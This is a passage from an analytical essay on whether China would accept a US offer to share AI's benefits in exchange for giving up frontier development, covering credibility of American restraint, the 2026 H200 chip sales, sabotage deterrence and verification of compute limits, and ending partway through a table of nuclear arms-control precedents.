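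*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to find such a guarantee. Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is less than Aschenbrenner would promise China, but they still find such a promise hard to make credible.

One reason is that whatever restrains America today might not restrain a much more powerful America. A financial penalty that looks enormous now could look trivial after years of AI-driven growth. Another is that intentions change. A new president may not share the old one's views, and the same officials may become more aggressive when they realise how much they could get away with.

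Patell and Guest consider the usual ways of making a promise believable. A president could make it publicly to make breaking it embarrassing, but American voters might not object to breaking a promise to an adversary if they gained from it. A dominant America might also care less about its reputation abroad. Spending a lot of money upfront to show goodwill works even less well, because an aggressive America would gladly spend it too. It would have even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm until it was strong enough to ignore them.

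They are more hopeful about a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke the agreement, though the deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from cheating. In theory, the United States could also build AI systems that can't or won't help it attack other countries' sovereignty. But developers can't yet make models refuse requests reliably, and China would need to be sure that the United States had no secret second system in another data centre.

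Patell and Guest think several such measures together might be enough in realistic conditions. Rivals may need less reassurance because they doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, doubt that the United States would abuse it, or expect to catch up eventually.

This is somewhat encouraging about avoiding war, the paper's subject, but less so about the later deal. A promise good enough to stop China from attacking may not be good enough to make it give up frontier development. Some of the same doubts would also make China more likely to keep competing. If Beijing thinks the American lead is temporary, it has less to fear from American dominance but a better reason to refuse the offer and wait.

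Fearon also mentions that a rising state can address this problem by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers did when they let their rivals make compensating gains. Amodei's June 2026 coalition would do something like this by sharing chips with China if it met the coalition's standards. China would then have less need to trust the coalition, but it would also be free to stay at the frontier.

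### Which reasons for racing clash with the later deal?

Assuming that China is indifferent to AI's dangers conflicts only mildly with expecting a later deal, because fear isn't the only motive for restraint. An indifferent China would have one fewer reason to accept, so the United States would have to offer more or gain a longer lead.

The assumption that China races out of rivalry is the most consistent with expecting a later deal. If China races because it fears falling behind, its choices should depend on its chance of winning, which an American lead would reduce. Anthropic calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states.

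There is some tension even here, because people who argue from rivalry usually say that the frontier is extremely valuable. The more valuable it is, the less likely a share of the benefits is to make up for losing it. If catching up is worth 200 to China instead of 100, the value of refusing in the top row of the table rises from 10 to 30, and China turns down the offer it would otherwise have accepted.

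This helps explain an apparent conflict between two of Amodei's essays. In 2024 he expected adversaries to accept a bargain eventually, but in January 2026 he saw no way to convince them to stop. The statements are consistent because in 2024 he was imagining a China that was isolated and far behind, while in 2026 he was imagining a pause by the democracies, which would give China an excellent chance of catching up. But the lack of enforcement that worried him in 2026 would be just as much of a problem for his earlier bargain.

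Assuming distrust conflicts quite seriously with expecting a later deal. Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise of peace. They can't build trust through repeated dealings either, because the first betrayal may be fatal. Aschenbrenner's fear of a breakout is much the same.

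A large lead would protect the United States if China broke the deal and raced ahead, since China would start from so far behind. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner explains that nuclear arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. An AI lead would give only the United States that kind of protection, so China would depend more than ever on the United States keeping its word.

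Better verification, meaning better ways for each party to check that the other is keeping an agreement, would help with this. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes both extending the American lead and developing verification technology for parties that distrust each other. But even if China caught a far stronger America cheating, it might not be able to do anything about it. Someone who rejects a treaty today because nobody could enforce it therefore needs to explain who would enforce the later deal against the United States.

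The regime argument conflicts most with expecting a deal, although part of it could support one. A party that cares above all about staying in power should highly value a promise to leave it alone, so non-interference might be the most attractive thing America could offer. But the people who find the regime argument most convincing have the strongest reasons to break that promise. If the Communist Party would use AI to make its rule permanent, leaving it alone means abandoning the Chinese people to that rule.

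Amodei's January essay would give Beijing plenty of reasons to doubt such a promise. He supports using AI to help democracies' intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises the possibility, without quite endorsing it, that autocracy will be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official who read this would probably conclude that any non-interference was temporary. And if the Party is as determined to dominate others as the regime argument assumes, Americans would have to suspect that it had signed only to gain time.

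These suspicions don't rule out a deal, since enemies who expect the worst of each other sometimes sign agreements. But someone who races mainly because of China's regime would do better to plan for China to refuse, as Amodei does in his June 2026 proposal.

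## Would a share of AI's benefits persuade a China that does not fear AI?

Suppose China's leaders are indifferent to catastrophic risk, and the United States offers them a share of AI's benefits with no threat if they refuse. They might still accept if they cared more about what AI can do for China than about who builds the best model.

### What China wants from AI

The offer of a share of AI's benefits is most likely to persuade China if its policy aims at applying AI and not at reaching AGI, as Kyle Chan testified to Congress. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), published by the American think tank Brookings, reports that "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, is a priority in China's latest five-year plan and a key target for a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. China's spending on computing is far below the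 American level. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a similar strategy, which some observers call "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. Until then, it accepts having models one or two years behind America's and hopes to win by putting them to work sooner in factories, robots and weapons. The post argues that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence, because otherwise being a year or two behind would alarm them. This account relies mostly on personal conversations, but it is consistent with Chan's.

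Leaders who think this way would accept less in return for giving up the frontier. In the model from the previous section, a China with no fear of AI and an even chance of catching up refused the deal, because refusing was worth 40 and accepting was worth 20. If catching up is worth 50 to China instead of 100, refusing is worth 15, less than the 20 from accepting, so China accepts.

But the evidence that Beijing cares little about the frontier is mixed. Chan thinks the emphasis on applications comes partly from a shortage of chips and capital, so Beijing might care more about the frontier if it had more of both. He also notes that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about achieving AGI. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* that China aims to be the world's AI leader by 2030.

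Bresnick also describes a report by his research centre at Georgetown University that examined thousands of the Chinese military's public procurement documents. The military was asking for AI that could control drone swarms, identify targets and help commanders decide faster. The United States would be very unlikely to share AI of that kind. A China that accepted the deal might get the medicines and the economic growth, but its armed forces would fall further behind.

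### Getting the benefits without a deal

Even the offer of civilian benefits is less persuasive if China can get many of them anyway. In the example above, suppose that if China failed to catch up, following closely would still give it benefits worth 20, half of those promised. Since China has an even chance of failing, this adds 10 to the value of refusing, bringing it to 25, and China again turns the offer down.

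Chinese labs follow partly by distillation, training their models on the answers of stronger ones. American companies try to block this, and Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of getting around the blocks with thousands of fraudulent accounts. It cites a former researcher at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who called distillation a shortcut that saves labs from investing in their own data. Distillation complicates an entente strategy because, as long as American companies sell access to their best models, a bigger American lead also gives Chinese labs better models to copy.

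Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only so far and doesn't fully explain China's progress. Chinese labs have also made innovations of their own, many of which get more out of scarce chips. DeepSeek, for example, developed a design that reduces the computing and memory its models need. So even if American companies stopped all distillation of their models, China would probably keep much of its ability to follow American labs.

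Smuggled chips also help China. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, America would add ten times as much.

Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and wants more money for catching smugglers. The government has already acted against another route, the renting of American chips in foreign data centres. A rule issued on 16 November, described in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. Supporters say these measures would protect the American lead. They would also make an offer to share AI's benefits more valuable to China, which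 has no need to bargain for what it can take.

American export controls might also encourage China to make more of its own chips. Chan believes the controls turned a long-standing effort to build a Chinese chip industry into an urgent national programme. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls. Both could be right, since the controls may have sped up an effort already under way.

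Fast following works well if being a year behind does little harm, but if American AI became superintelligent during that year, China's robots and drones might not matter much. Chinese leaders who came to believe this would be less content to follow, but they would also want more in return for giving up the frontier.

### Depending on a rival

A deal would help China most by providing benefits it can't get by itself, but those are also the benefits the United States could cut off.

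Astral Codex Ten doubts that China would accept such dependence, because its leaders are determined never again to rely on outside powers for industry after what they call a century of humiliation. The blog goes too far in claiming that China has never settled for foreign technology, but recent policy supports the general point. Bresnick reports that Beijing has told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools at home. He thinks China knows that the United States could restrict its access at any time, even after a temporary relaxation.

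Beijing is accepting less computing power in exchange for independence from American chips. According to Chan, Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% of the market before 2023. But the Chinese chips are scarce and less powerful than the ones they replace. Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Bresnick estimates that these will provide less than 1% of the computing capacity that Huawei's American competitors will produce.

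### The H200 test

The sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China is the closest thing so far to a real test of whether a share of AI's benefits would persuade China. The H200 was the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). American rules kept it out of China until President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales in exchange for a 25% fee, the legal news site JD Supra reported.

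The Commerce Department put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials, who had refused licences by default, would now judge each application separately. Exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own users. None of the conditions required China to limit its development of frontier AI. The official in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a bureau press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

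By May, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had earned nothing from them and didn't know whether Beijing would let the chips in. In July, Chinese officials told several companies that they could buy a limited number. The total might be under 200,000, less than half of what a single large data centre can use. Companies had to explain why they needed the H200. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that they also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do.

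The first reported deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their American licences allowed each company up to 100,000. According to a Hong Kong report, Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, Beijing wanted companies to keep the chips outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers. Companies could use them in Hong Kong, but the city didn't have enough data centres for large numbers of them.

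By early November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending 25 October, but was no longer shipping any. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

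Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that there had been "a paucity of orders" from the Chinese as they tried to build their own supply of chips. He thought they were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent was right about Beijing's policy, but his remark is misleading about demand. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government was restricting purchases. American licensing was probably not the main obstacle, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

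This is evidence against the idea that a share of AI's benefits would persuade China to accept a deal. Beijing turned down most of a benefit that its own companies badly wanted, even though the United States demanded no restraint in return. Its reasons included protecting Chinese chipmakers, concerns about cybersecurity and a reluctance to depend on America. By November, that reluctance looked fairly sensible. In less than a year, Washington had eased its controls on the H200 and then tightened its rules on renting chips abroad, and Nvidia had started and stopped deliveries, which would have disrupted any company that had planned its next model around a steady supply of H200s.

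Beijing's instructions about how to use the chips also suggest an interest in frontier models. It was willing to let companies import H200s for training new models, but wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference, the everyday running of finished models. If Beijing cared only about applying AI, one might expect it to want the most help with inference. Instead it accepted some dependence on America to get better models. The simplest explanation is that Chinese chips are good enough for inference but not yet for the hardest training. The analysts in Feng's report also see the imports as a temporary way to ease the bottleneck in frontier training while domestic chipmakers catch up. Even so, a government with little interest in frontier models could have left that bottleneck alone.

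Beijing hasn't rejected American hardware altogether. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that needs no special permission from Washington, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. China seems to limit its dependence on American hardware most strictly where buying it would do the most harm to its own chip industry.

We can't infer from this episode how China would respond to the later deal, because Nvidia was offering a sale and Beijing never had to weigh a benefit against giving up frontier development. The H200 was also no longer Nvidia's best chip, and China could refuse it without losing much while it was only months behind and had other ways to get computing power. If China were several years behind, it might be less selective. Chips are also an unusual benefit, because imported chips compete directly with an industry that Beijing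 wants to build, so its reluctance to buy them is weak evidence about whether it would refuse other benefits, such as a cure for cancer.

### The Party's rule

Some benefits could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Amodei's 2024 bargain ties the benefits to promoting democracy, and China's leaders are unlikely to think any amount of medicine or growth makes up for that. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference avoids this problem, at least in principle.

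But the technology could threaten the Party even if the agreement didn't. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, the world's top AI systems "are shaped by democratic values" and make it harder for authoritarian states to violate people's rights. Anthropic considers this an advantage, but the Party, which Anthropic says already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, would not.

Beijing would therefore want versions it could control. The United States would have to choose between supplying AI that helps with censorship, which Amodei's June 2026 conditions would forbid, and withholding a large part of the promised benefits. Finished products would be easier to agree on, since a new drug or a better battery works the same way under any government.

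### Could America make the promise credible?

Finished products would also leave China less dependent on the United States. The following comparison is a rough one, but it shows that the form of the benefit matters a great deal:

| Benefit | Could the United States take it back? | Would it help China return to the frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| New medicines and materials | No, once China can make them itself | Mostly not |
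| Money | It could stop future payments | Yes, if China spent it on AI |
| Use of models on American servers | Yes, immediately | Somewhat, through distillation |
| Copies of models | It could withhold newer ones | Yes |
| Chips | It could withhold replacements | Yes, a great deal |

Medicines do best on both counts, but they are only part of what AI offers, and China would still depend on the United States for future discoveries. Chips and copies of models would give China more independence, but that independence would worry Americans who feared a breakout.

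Most proposals for sharing AI's benefits are aimed at poorer or less advanced countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an organisation that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to societies that can't afford to build their own. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes benefit sharing as an incentive mainly for states not at the forefront. Those states would give up little by agreeing not to build frontier AI, whereas China would give up the second-best AI industry in the world.

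*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the idea to China, in a scenario where China receives the previous generation of American models or a direct share of American economic growth. At the current gap of four to nine months, China could soon build similar models itself, so access to them would be worth much more if America had a long lead. But in the scenario, America is mainly the one that slows down, because China has threatened war over the prospect of American superintelligence. The benefits are an added incentive in a deal that restrains the leader, which is close to the opposite of the aim of an entente strategy.

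*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers the most direct answer to China's fear of being cut off. It proposes equipping AI chips with devices that enforce agreed rules about their use. The United States could then put a model on China's chips irreversibly, and China could run it in private. This would protect what China had already received, but it wouldn't guarantee that China would get the next model, and old models lose their value quickly.

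The same paper proposes a mutual veto. Each group of countries could disable much of the other's AI computing by withholding a kind of operating licence that the chips would need to work. Neither side would be expected to do this often. The veto is meant to let a country that has fallen behind press the leader to slow down or share technology. For example, if the United States stopped sharing, China could threaten to shut down American data centres.

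In theory, this meets the second difficulty better than any promise could, because China would no longer have to rely on American goodwill. But both countries would need to fit the devices to nearly all of their advanced chips and be confident that the other had no hidden supply. Beijing already worries that American chips are a cybersecurity risk, and might not welcome one that a foreign government could switch off. Moving the shared computing to a third country wouldn't put the chips out of Washington's reach, because the American rule of 16 November applies to data centres abroad.

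The paper acknowledges that such a guarantee could fail if the countries' technology and economic strength drifted too far apart. An entente strategy aims to create that gap before making the offer, so the veto would be more useful to China if the two countries set it up early. Accepting the veto would also be strange for the United States if it had won the race, because the veto would let the Communist Party switch off much of American AI after the United States had raced for years to keep the Party from having that kind of power over it.

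## Would a losing China settle, and would the settlement hold?

China's leaders might settle because they expected to lose, even if they had no fear of AI and little interest in American benefits. Aschenbrenner is counting on this. He writes that once the United States is clearly going to win, the Chinese will know that "their only option is to come to the table".

But he wants to make the offer partly to prevent a last-ditch attack on the American programme, so he must think China would have at least one alternative to settling. It could also refuse and keep following, or sign the deal and cheat. For pressure alone to work, settling has to look better to Beijing than any of these.

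### How far behind would China have to be?

Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If Chinese models are now seven months behind, the average that Epoch AI found, the gap will reach 12 months by the end of 2028 only if Chinese labs take the next two years to make the progress that American labs made in 19 months. That seems possible, especially if chip controls tighten. For a 24-month gap, they would have to make only seven months' worth of progress in those two years, or nine months' worth if the gap is now nine months, the top of Ahmed's range. That would be a far sharper slowdown than any in China since 2023.

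Even then, China might not feel beaten. A Chinese leader who expected to match the best American models a year or two later could decide to wait. And if the competition has no finish line, as Anthropic thinks, China would never reach a point where it knew it could not win. Being a year or two behind would be hopeless for China only if America could use that time to do something irreversible.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive, because he expects AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up enormously. If they made it five times faster, a country that reached this point six months before its rival would make as much progress in those six months as it would in 30 months at today's pace. He thinks even the present gap might be enough to win, though he would want a longer one for safety.

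But China would still have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects a country with a couple of years' lead in superintelligence to be able to find submarines, sabotage missile launchers with tiny drones and shoot down any remaining missiles. Delaney is more doubtful in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. China can keep its nuclear command systems off any network hackers could reach, and an attempt to disable every missile would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation.

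If the United States couldn't safely disarm China even with superintelligence, a China that lost the race would be weaker and poorer than its rival but not at its mercy, and its leaders might find that bearable. Aschenbrenner's claim that China would have only one option therefore seems to hold only if the American lead is big enough to threaten China's nuclear forces. A lead of 12 to 24 months, Anthropic's figure, might or might not be big enough.

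### How would Beijing know that it had lost?

The lead also has to be visible, and in 2026 the apparent lead changed a lot within a few months. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which could find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. In July, Kimi K3 seemed for a while to have erased the American lead. As long as estimates of the lead differ this much, Chinese leaders can believe whichever ones they prefer.

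China's leaders might also misunderstand what they see. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Someone with those doubts could watch America win every test and conclude that it was spending a fortune on a dead end. A leadership that dismissed superintelligence would have little fear of it, but would also be hard to convince that China had lost.

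America could try to prove its lead with a demonstration, but a convincing one usually reveals something China can use. China can repair a weakness after seeing an attack on it, and Chinese labs can learn from any model they can query. Aschenbrenner wants American labs locked down to protect the lead, which would make it longer but harder to prove. Chinese spies might help convince Beijing that the lead is real, since it is more likely to believe them than an American press release.

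### What does the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what America would do with a large lead, of a year or two, that Beijing knew about. He imagines Xi Jinping realising his mistake, declaring a national emergency and starting a crash programme. America could hack the Chinese projects, seek approval for air strikes, share its AI to buy China off, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Gwern wants supporters of racing to say which option they would choose, and why they expect a government to carry it out when an easier stopgap will always be available.

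The later deal is a partial answer, and it is close to Gwern's idea of buying China off. But if America offers a deal from strength, it needs a response for when China refuses.

Mateusz argues that nothing very obvious would make a losing China settle. He considers a case where the United States lacks a decisive strategic advantage but has enough of a lead to win a war with China, with heavy losses. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still couldn't get the governments it wanted there. It also didn't attack the Soviet Union or North Korea to preserve a nuclear advantage, and he doubts that it would attack a much stronger China to preserve an advantage in AI.

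The comparison with Vietnam and Iraq makes the later deal look slightly harder to get than it is, because stopping a research programme is a smaller aim than replacing a government. America could also punish a refusal without going to war, for example by tightening its chip export controls, but it is already doing that and China hasn't given up.

Mateusz argues that it would be hard to stop a Chinese programme by hacking it. His example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. It took years to prepare, and much of the work was finding out how the target operated, which he thinks is hard to automate. China's engineers are also more numerous and better educated than Iran's. Part of this argument is weaker than when he made it in 2025, because UK AISI and CAISI found that the best American models can now get most of the way through a long attack on a simulated company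 network. But a secret Chinese data centre on high alert would be a much harder target.

Coming first would also not protect America from a rival that came second. Suppose that, years after losing the race, China built AI that had a 1 in 20 chance of disrupting American nuclear command. That would threaten America even if its own system could do the same to China every time. Washington would therefore want China to stay below certain capabilities indefinitely, and would need a way to verify that it did. Beijing has the same interest in limiting America. Neither country could easily secure such limits without an agreement, however large the lead.

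### Would China attack first?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals will sabotage any country that tries to dominate the world through AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), says that no superpower would stay passive while a rival made its lead insurmountable. It predicts that capable countries would threaten sabotage first, and that the threat alone might be enough to hold the leader back.

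China could start with cyberattacks on American data centres, then secretly cut cables or damage power supplies, and in the worst case fire missiles. Delaney breaks the prediction down into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only America has superintelligence | 70% | Its nuclear weapons would still deter America |
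| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China fears retaliation, or thinks it can catch up |
| America backs down to avoid a world war | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or move its AI underground |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that sabotage or the threat of it will stop America from building superintelligence alone. But the first two claims are enough to put the later deal in trouble, and the chance that both are true is 42%. A six-month delay would use up half of a 12-month lead. These are one analyst's guesses, but the risk would have to be much smaller before a supporter of racing could ignore it.

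One objection critics raise to MAIM is that it has no clear red line, because AI improves gradually and America could keep expanding its data centres without ever taking a step that seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that vague threats can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is still more careful than it would be if NATO countries never fired.

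Escalation is a more serious worry. The data centres that train AI also support the economy and the armed forces, so America might see an attack on them as the start of a larger war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. It also argues that deterrence would probably slow AI down without stopping it for good.

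These objections show that MAIM may be a bad way to keep the peace, but they offer less assurance that China wouldn't attack. A frightened government can start an unwise war. Even a China that does not fear AI itself might attack, because fear of American dominance would be enough.

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win, but China's best moment to attack comes shortly before that. He warns in a footnote that countries will have a big incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy pulls irreversibly ahead. An earlier offer would reduce this danger, but China would still have some hope of winning and so would be more likely to refuse.

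China might also use the threat of sabotage to get a different deal. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably be willing to limit its own AI if America slowed down too. Much of the pressure behind that agreement would come from China, and the limits would apply to both countries.

### Does Aschenbrenner's objection apply to his own deal?

Aschenbrenner rejects an early treaty because countries would be too tempted to break it and race ahead. In a footnote on arms control, he adds that disarmament is unstable when countries cut their weapons to very low levels or when technology is changing fast, because a country that cheats could then quickly outmatch everyone else.

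China might face the same temptation after signing his later deal. His best answer is that a Chinese breakout would start from too far behind. If America is 24 months ahead when China signs, and then pauses to make its own systems safe, a secret Chinese programme working at half its normal speed would need four years to draw level. That gives America a long time to notice. If the gap were only seven months, the programme would need 14 months. If America didn't pause, the programme would fall further behind every month.

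A strong leader therefore avoids much of the problem, and Aschenbrenner can consistently reject a treaty now and expect one later. But China could become dangerous without catching up. If a secret Chinese programme could design a terrible bioweapon or interfere with nuclear command, America's better AI might not offset the threat.

America would then have to enforce the deal. Delaney distinguishes between a decisive advantage, with which America could get its way but might suffer serious harm, and an overwhelming one, with which it could do so almost unharmed. With an overwhelming advantage, America could easily punish cheating, but it would hardly need China's agreement. America would value a deal much more if its advantage were only decisive, because a deal would do it less harm than a fight. But the harm it would risk in a fight might also make China doubt that America would really fight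 over a hidden data centre.

The later deal is therefore most useful when America is strong enough to make China give up hope but not strong enough to enforce the terms easily. The deal then depends heavily on catching violations early, while America can still respond without going to war.

### Checking that China isn't building

To verify that a country is not developing frontier AI, inspectors have to rule it out everywhere in the country's territory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this task into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones.

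Watching known chips is the easiest task. China would move them to sites where inspectors and tamper-proof cameras could watch them. Instruments would measure the flow of power and data, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gave the same results. If they were still unsure, they could cut the power.

Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is also feasible today because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch firm makes the essential lithography machines. But the coalition would also need inspectors inside China's chip factories, and any factory they couldn't track would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave questions of sovereignty aside, but those questions would probably be decisive for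 Beijing, which has spent years building a chip industry that America can't shut down.

Finding hidden chips is the weak point. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large sites. A data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks far too big for the building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. With 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four of those. If a government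 actively hides its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even those with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected.

How much this matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Four of the treaty proposals they reviewed would ban training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The table gives a rough idea of how long a hidden site would take to reach three such limits, assuming that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

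| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

If only runs above 10²⁷ operations are dangerous, China would need a very large secret site to break the agreement in a reasonable time, and inspectors would have a fair chance of finding it. If runs of 10²⁵ operations are dangerous too, China could break the agreement within a year using a site that satellites might easily miss.

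The dangerous level of computing will also fall as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less. If the amount needed falls by two thirds every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips when China signs would need about 11,000 after two years and about 1,200 after four. An agreement that inspectors could enforce at first might become unenforceable within one presidential term.

Negotiators could try to slow this down by also restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with scientists, AI systems that review a company's code, and sting operations. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide do work that would need monitoring.

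But research is easier to hide than training. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Researchers need more chips to test whether an idea still works in a large model, so a secret programme would become easier to detect as it approached the frontier. But AI systems may soon do most AI research, and they are easier to copy and conceal than human experts.

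By mid-2026, researchers had a good list of methods but not a working system. Scher says some of his 28 measures aren't ready to use. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover how America and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after someone finds a violation. Arms control experience isn't entirely encouraging either. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, with no right of refusal, but none has ever done so.

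A superintelligent America might do much better. If its AI could find submarines, as Aschenbrenner expects, it could presumably find data centres. This is a reasonable hope, but the deal would then depend on abilities nobody has yet demonstrated, and China would have to accept that surveillance.

### Why fear would make cheating less likely

If China signed only because it was losing, it would still have its original reason to build frontier AI. The deal would look worse to Beijing every year if inspectors became careless or America's lead shrank. If China also feared the technology, it would have a second reason to keep its word, because its own secret project might go wrong.

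Suppose a secret programme would be worth 60 to China if it went undetected and −40 if it were caught. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier model of whether China would accept. If China gave no weight to the risk of catastrophe, it would cheat unless it thought the chance of getting caught was above 60%. Now suppose China believes that an undetected programme would carry a 10% risk of a catastrophe valued at −500. That lowers the expected value of an undetected programme from 60 to 10, so a 20% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter China. If it believed the risk of catastrophe was 12% or more, it wouldn't cheat even without inspectors.

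America could make up for the lack of fear with harsher punishment. If China lost 140 instead of 40 when caught, a 30% chance of detection would deter it even if it were indifferent. But the harsher the punishment, the more likely China is to doubt that America would risk imposing it on a nuclear power.

Fear of AI makes cheating less attractive to a government only if the government also fears what its own laboratories could do. A government that feared reckless American AI but was confident in its own engineers might start a secret project to protect itself.

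It would probably also make the inspectors' work easier. Many of Scher's measures depend on people inside the country, such as engineers who report a secret project or leaders who tell their officials to refuse illegal orders. A Chinese engineer would have a strong reason to risk reporting a secret project if she thought it might kill her family, but if she thought the ban was only meant to keep China weak, she would be more likely to volunteer for the project.

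## What happened when nuclear powers made similar offers?

Amodei compares the benefits he would offer to Atoms for Peace. Aschenbrenner claims in Situational Awareness that trading peaceful nuclear technology for nonproliferation, backed by American military power, is "the only path that's been shown to work". This approach worked with many countries, but few were in a position similar to China's.

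These five cases come closest to the later deal:

| Case | What the leaders offered | What they asked | What the other side feared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946: United States to Soviet Union | Peaceful atomic energy and an eventual end to American bombs | International control of all dangerous nuclear work | A lasting American monopoly | Refusal, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
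| Atoms for Peace, 1953: United States to many countries | Reactors, materials and training | Peaceful use only | Intrusive foreign inspections | Wide acceptance, but India tested a device in 1974 |
| Test ban, 1963: United States, Britain and Soviet Union to everyone else | Very little | No tests except underground | For China, a closed nuclear club | Chinese refusal, and a Chinese bomb in 1964 |
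| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968: nuclear powers to everyone else | Civilian technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament | No nuclear weapons | Inferior status, or a neighbour's bomb | Nearly every country joined |
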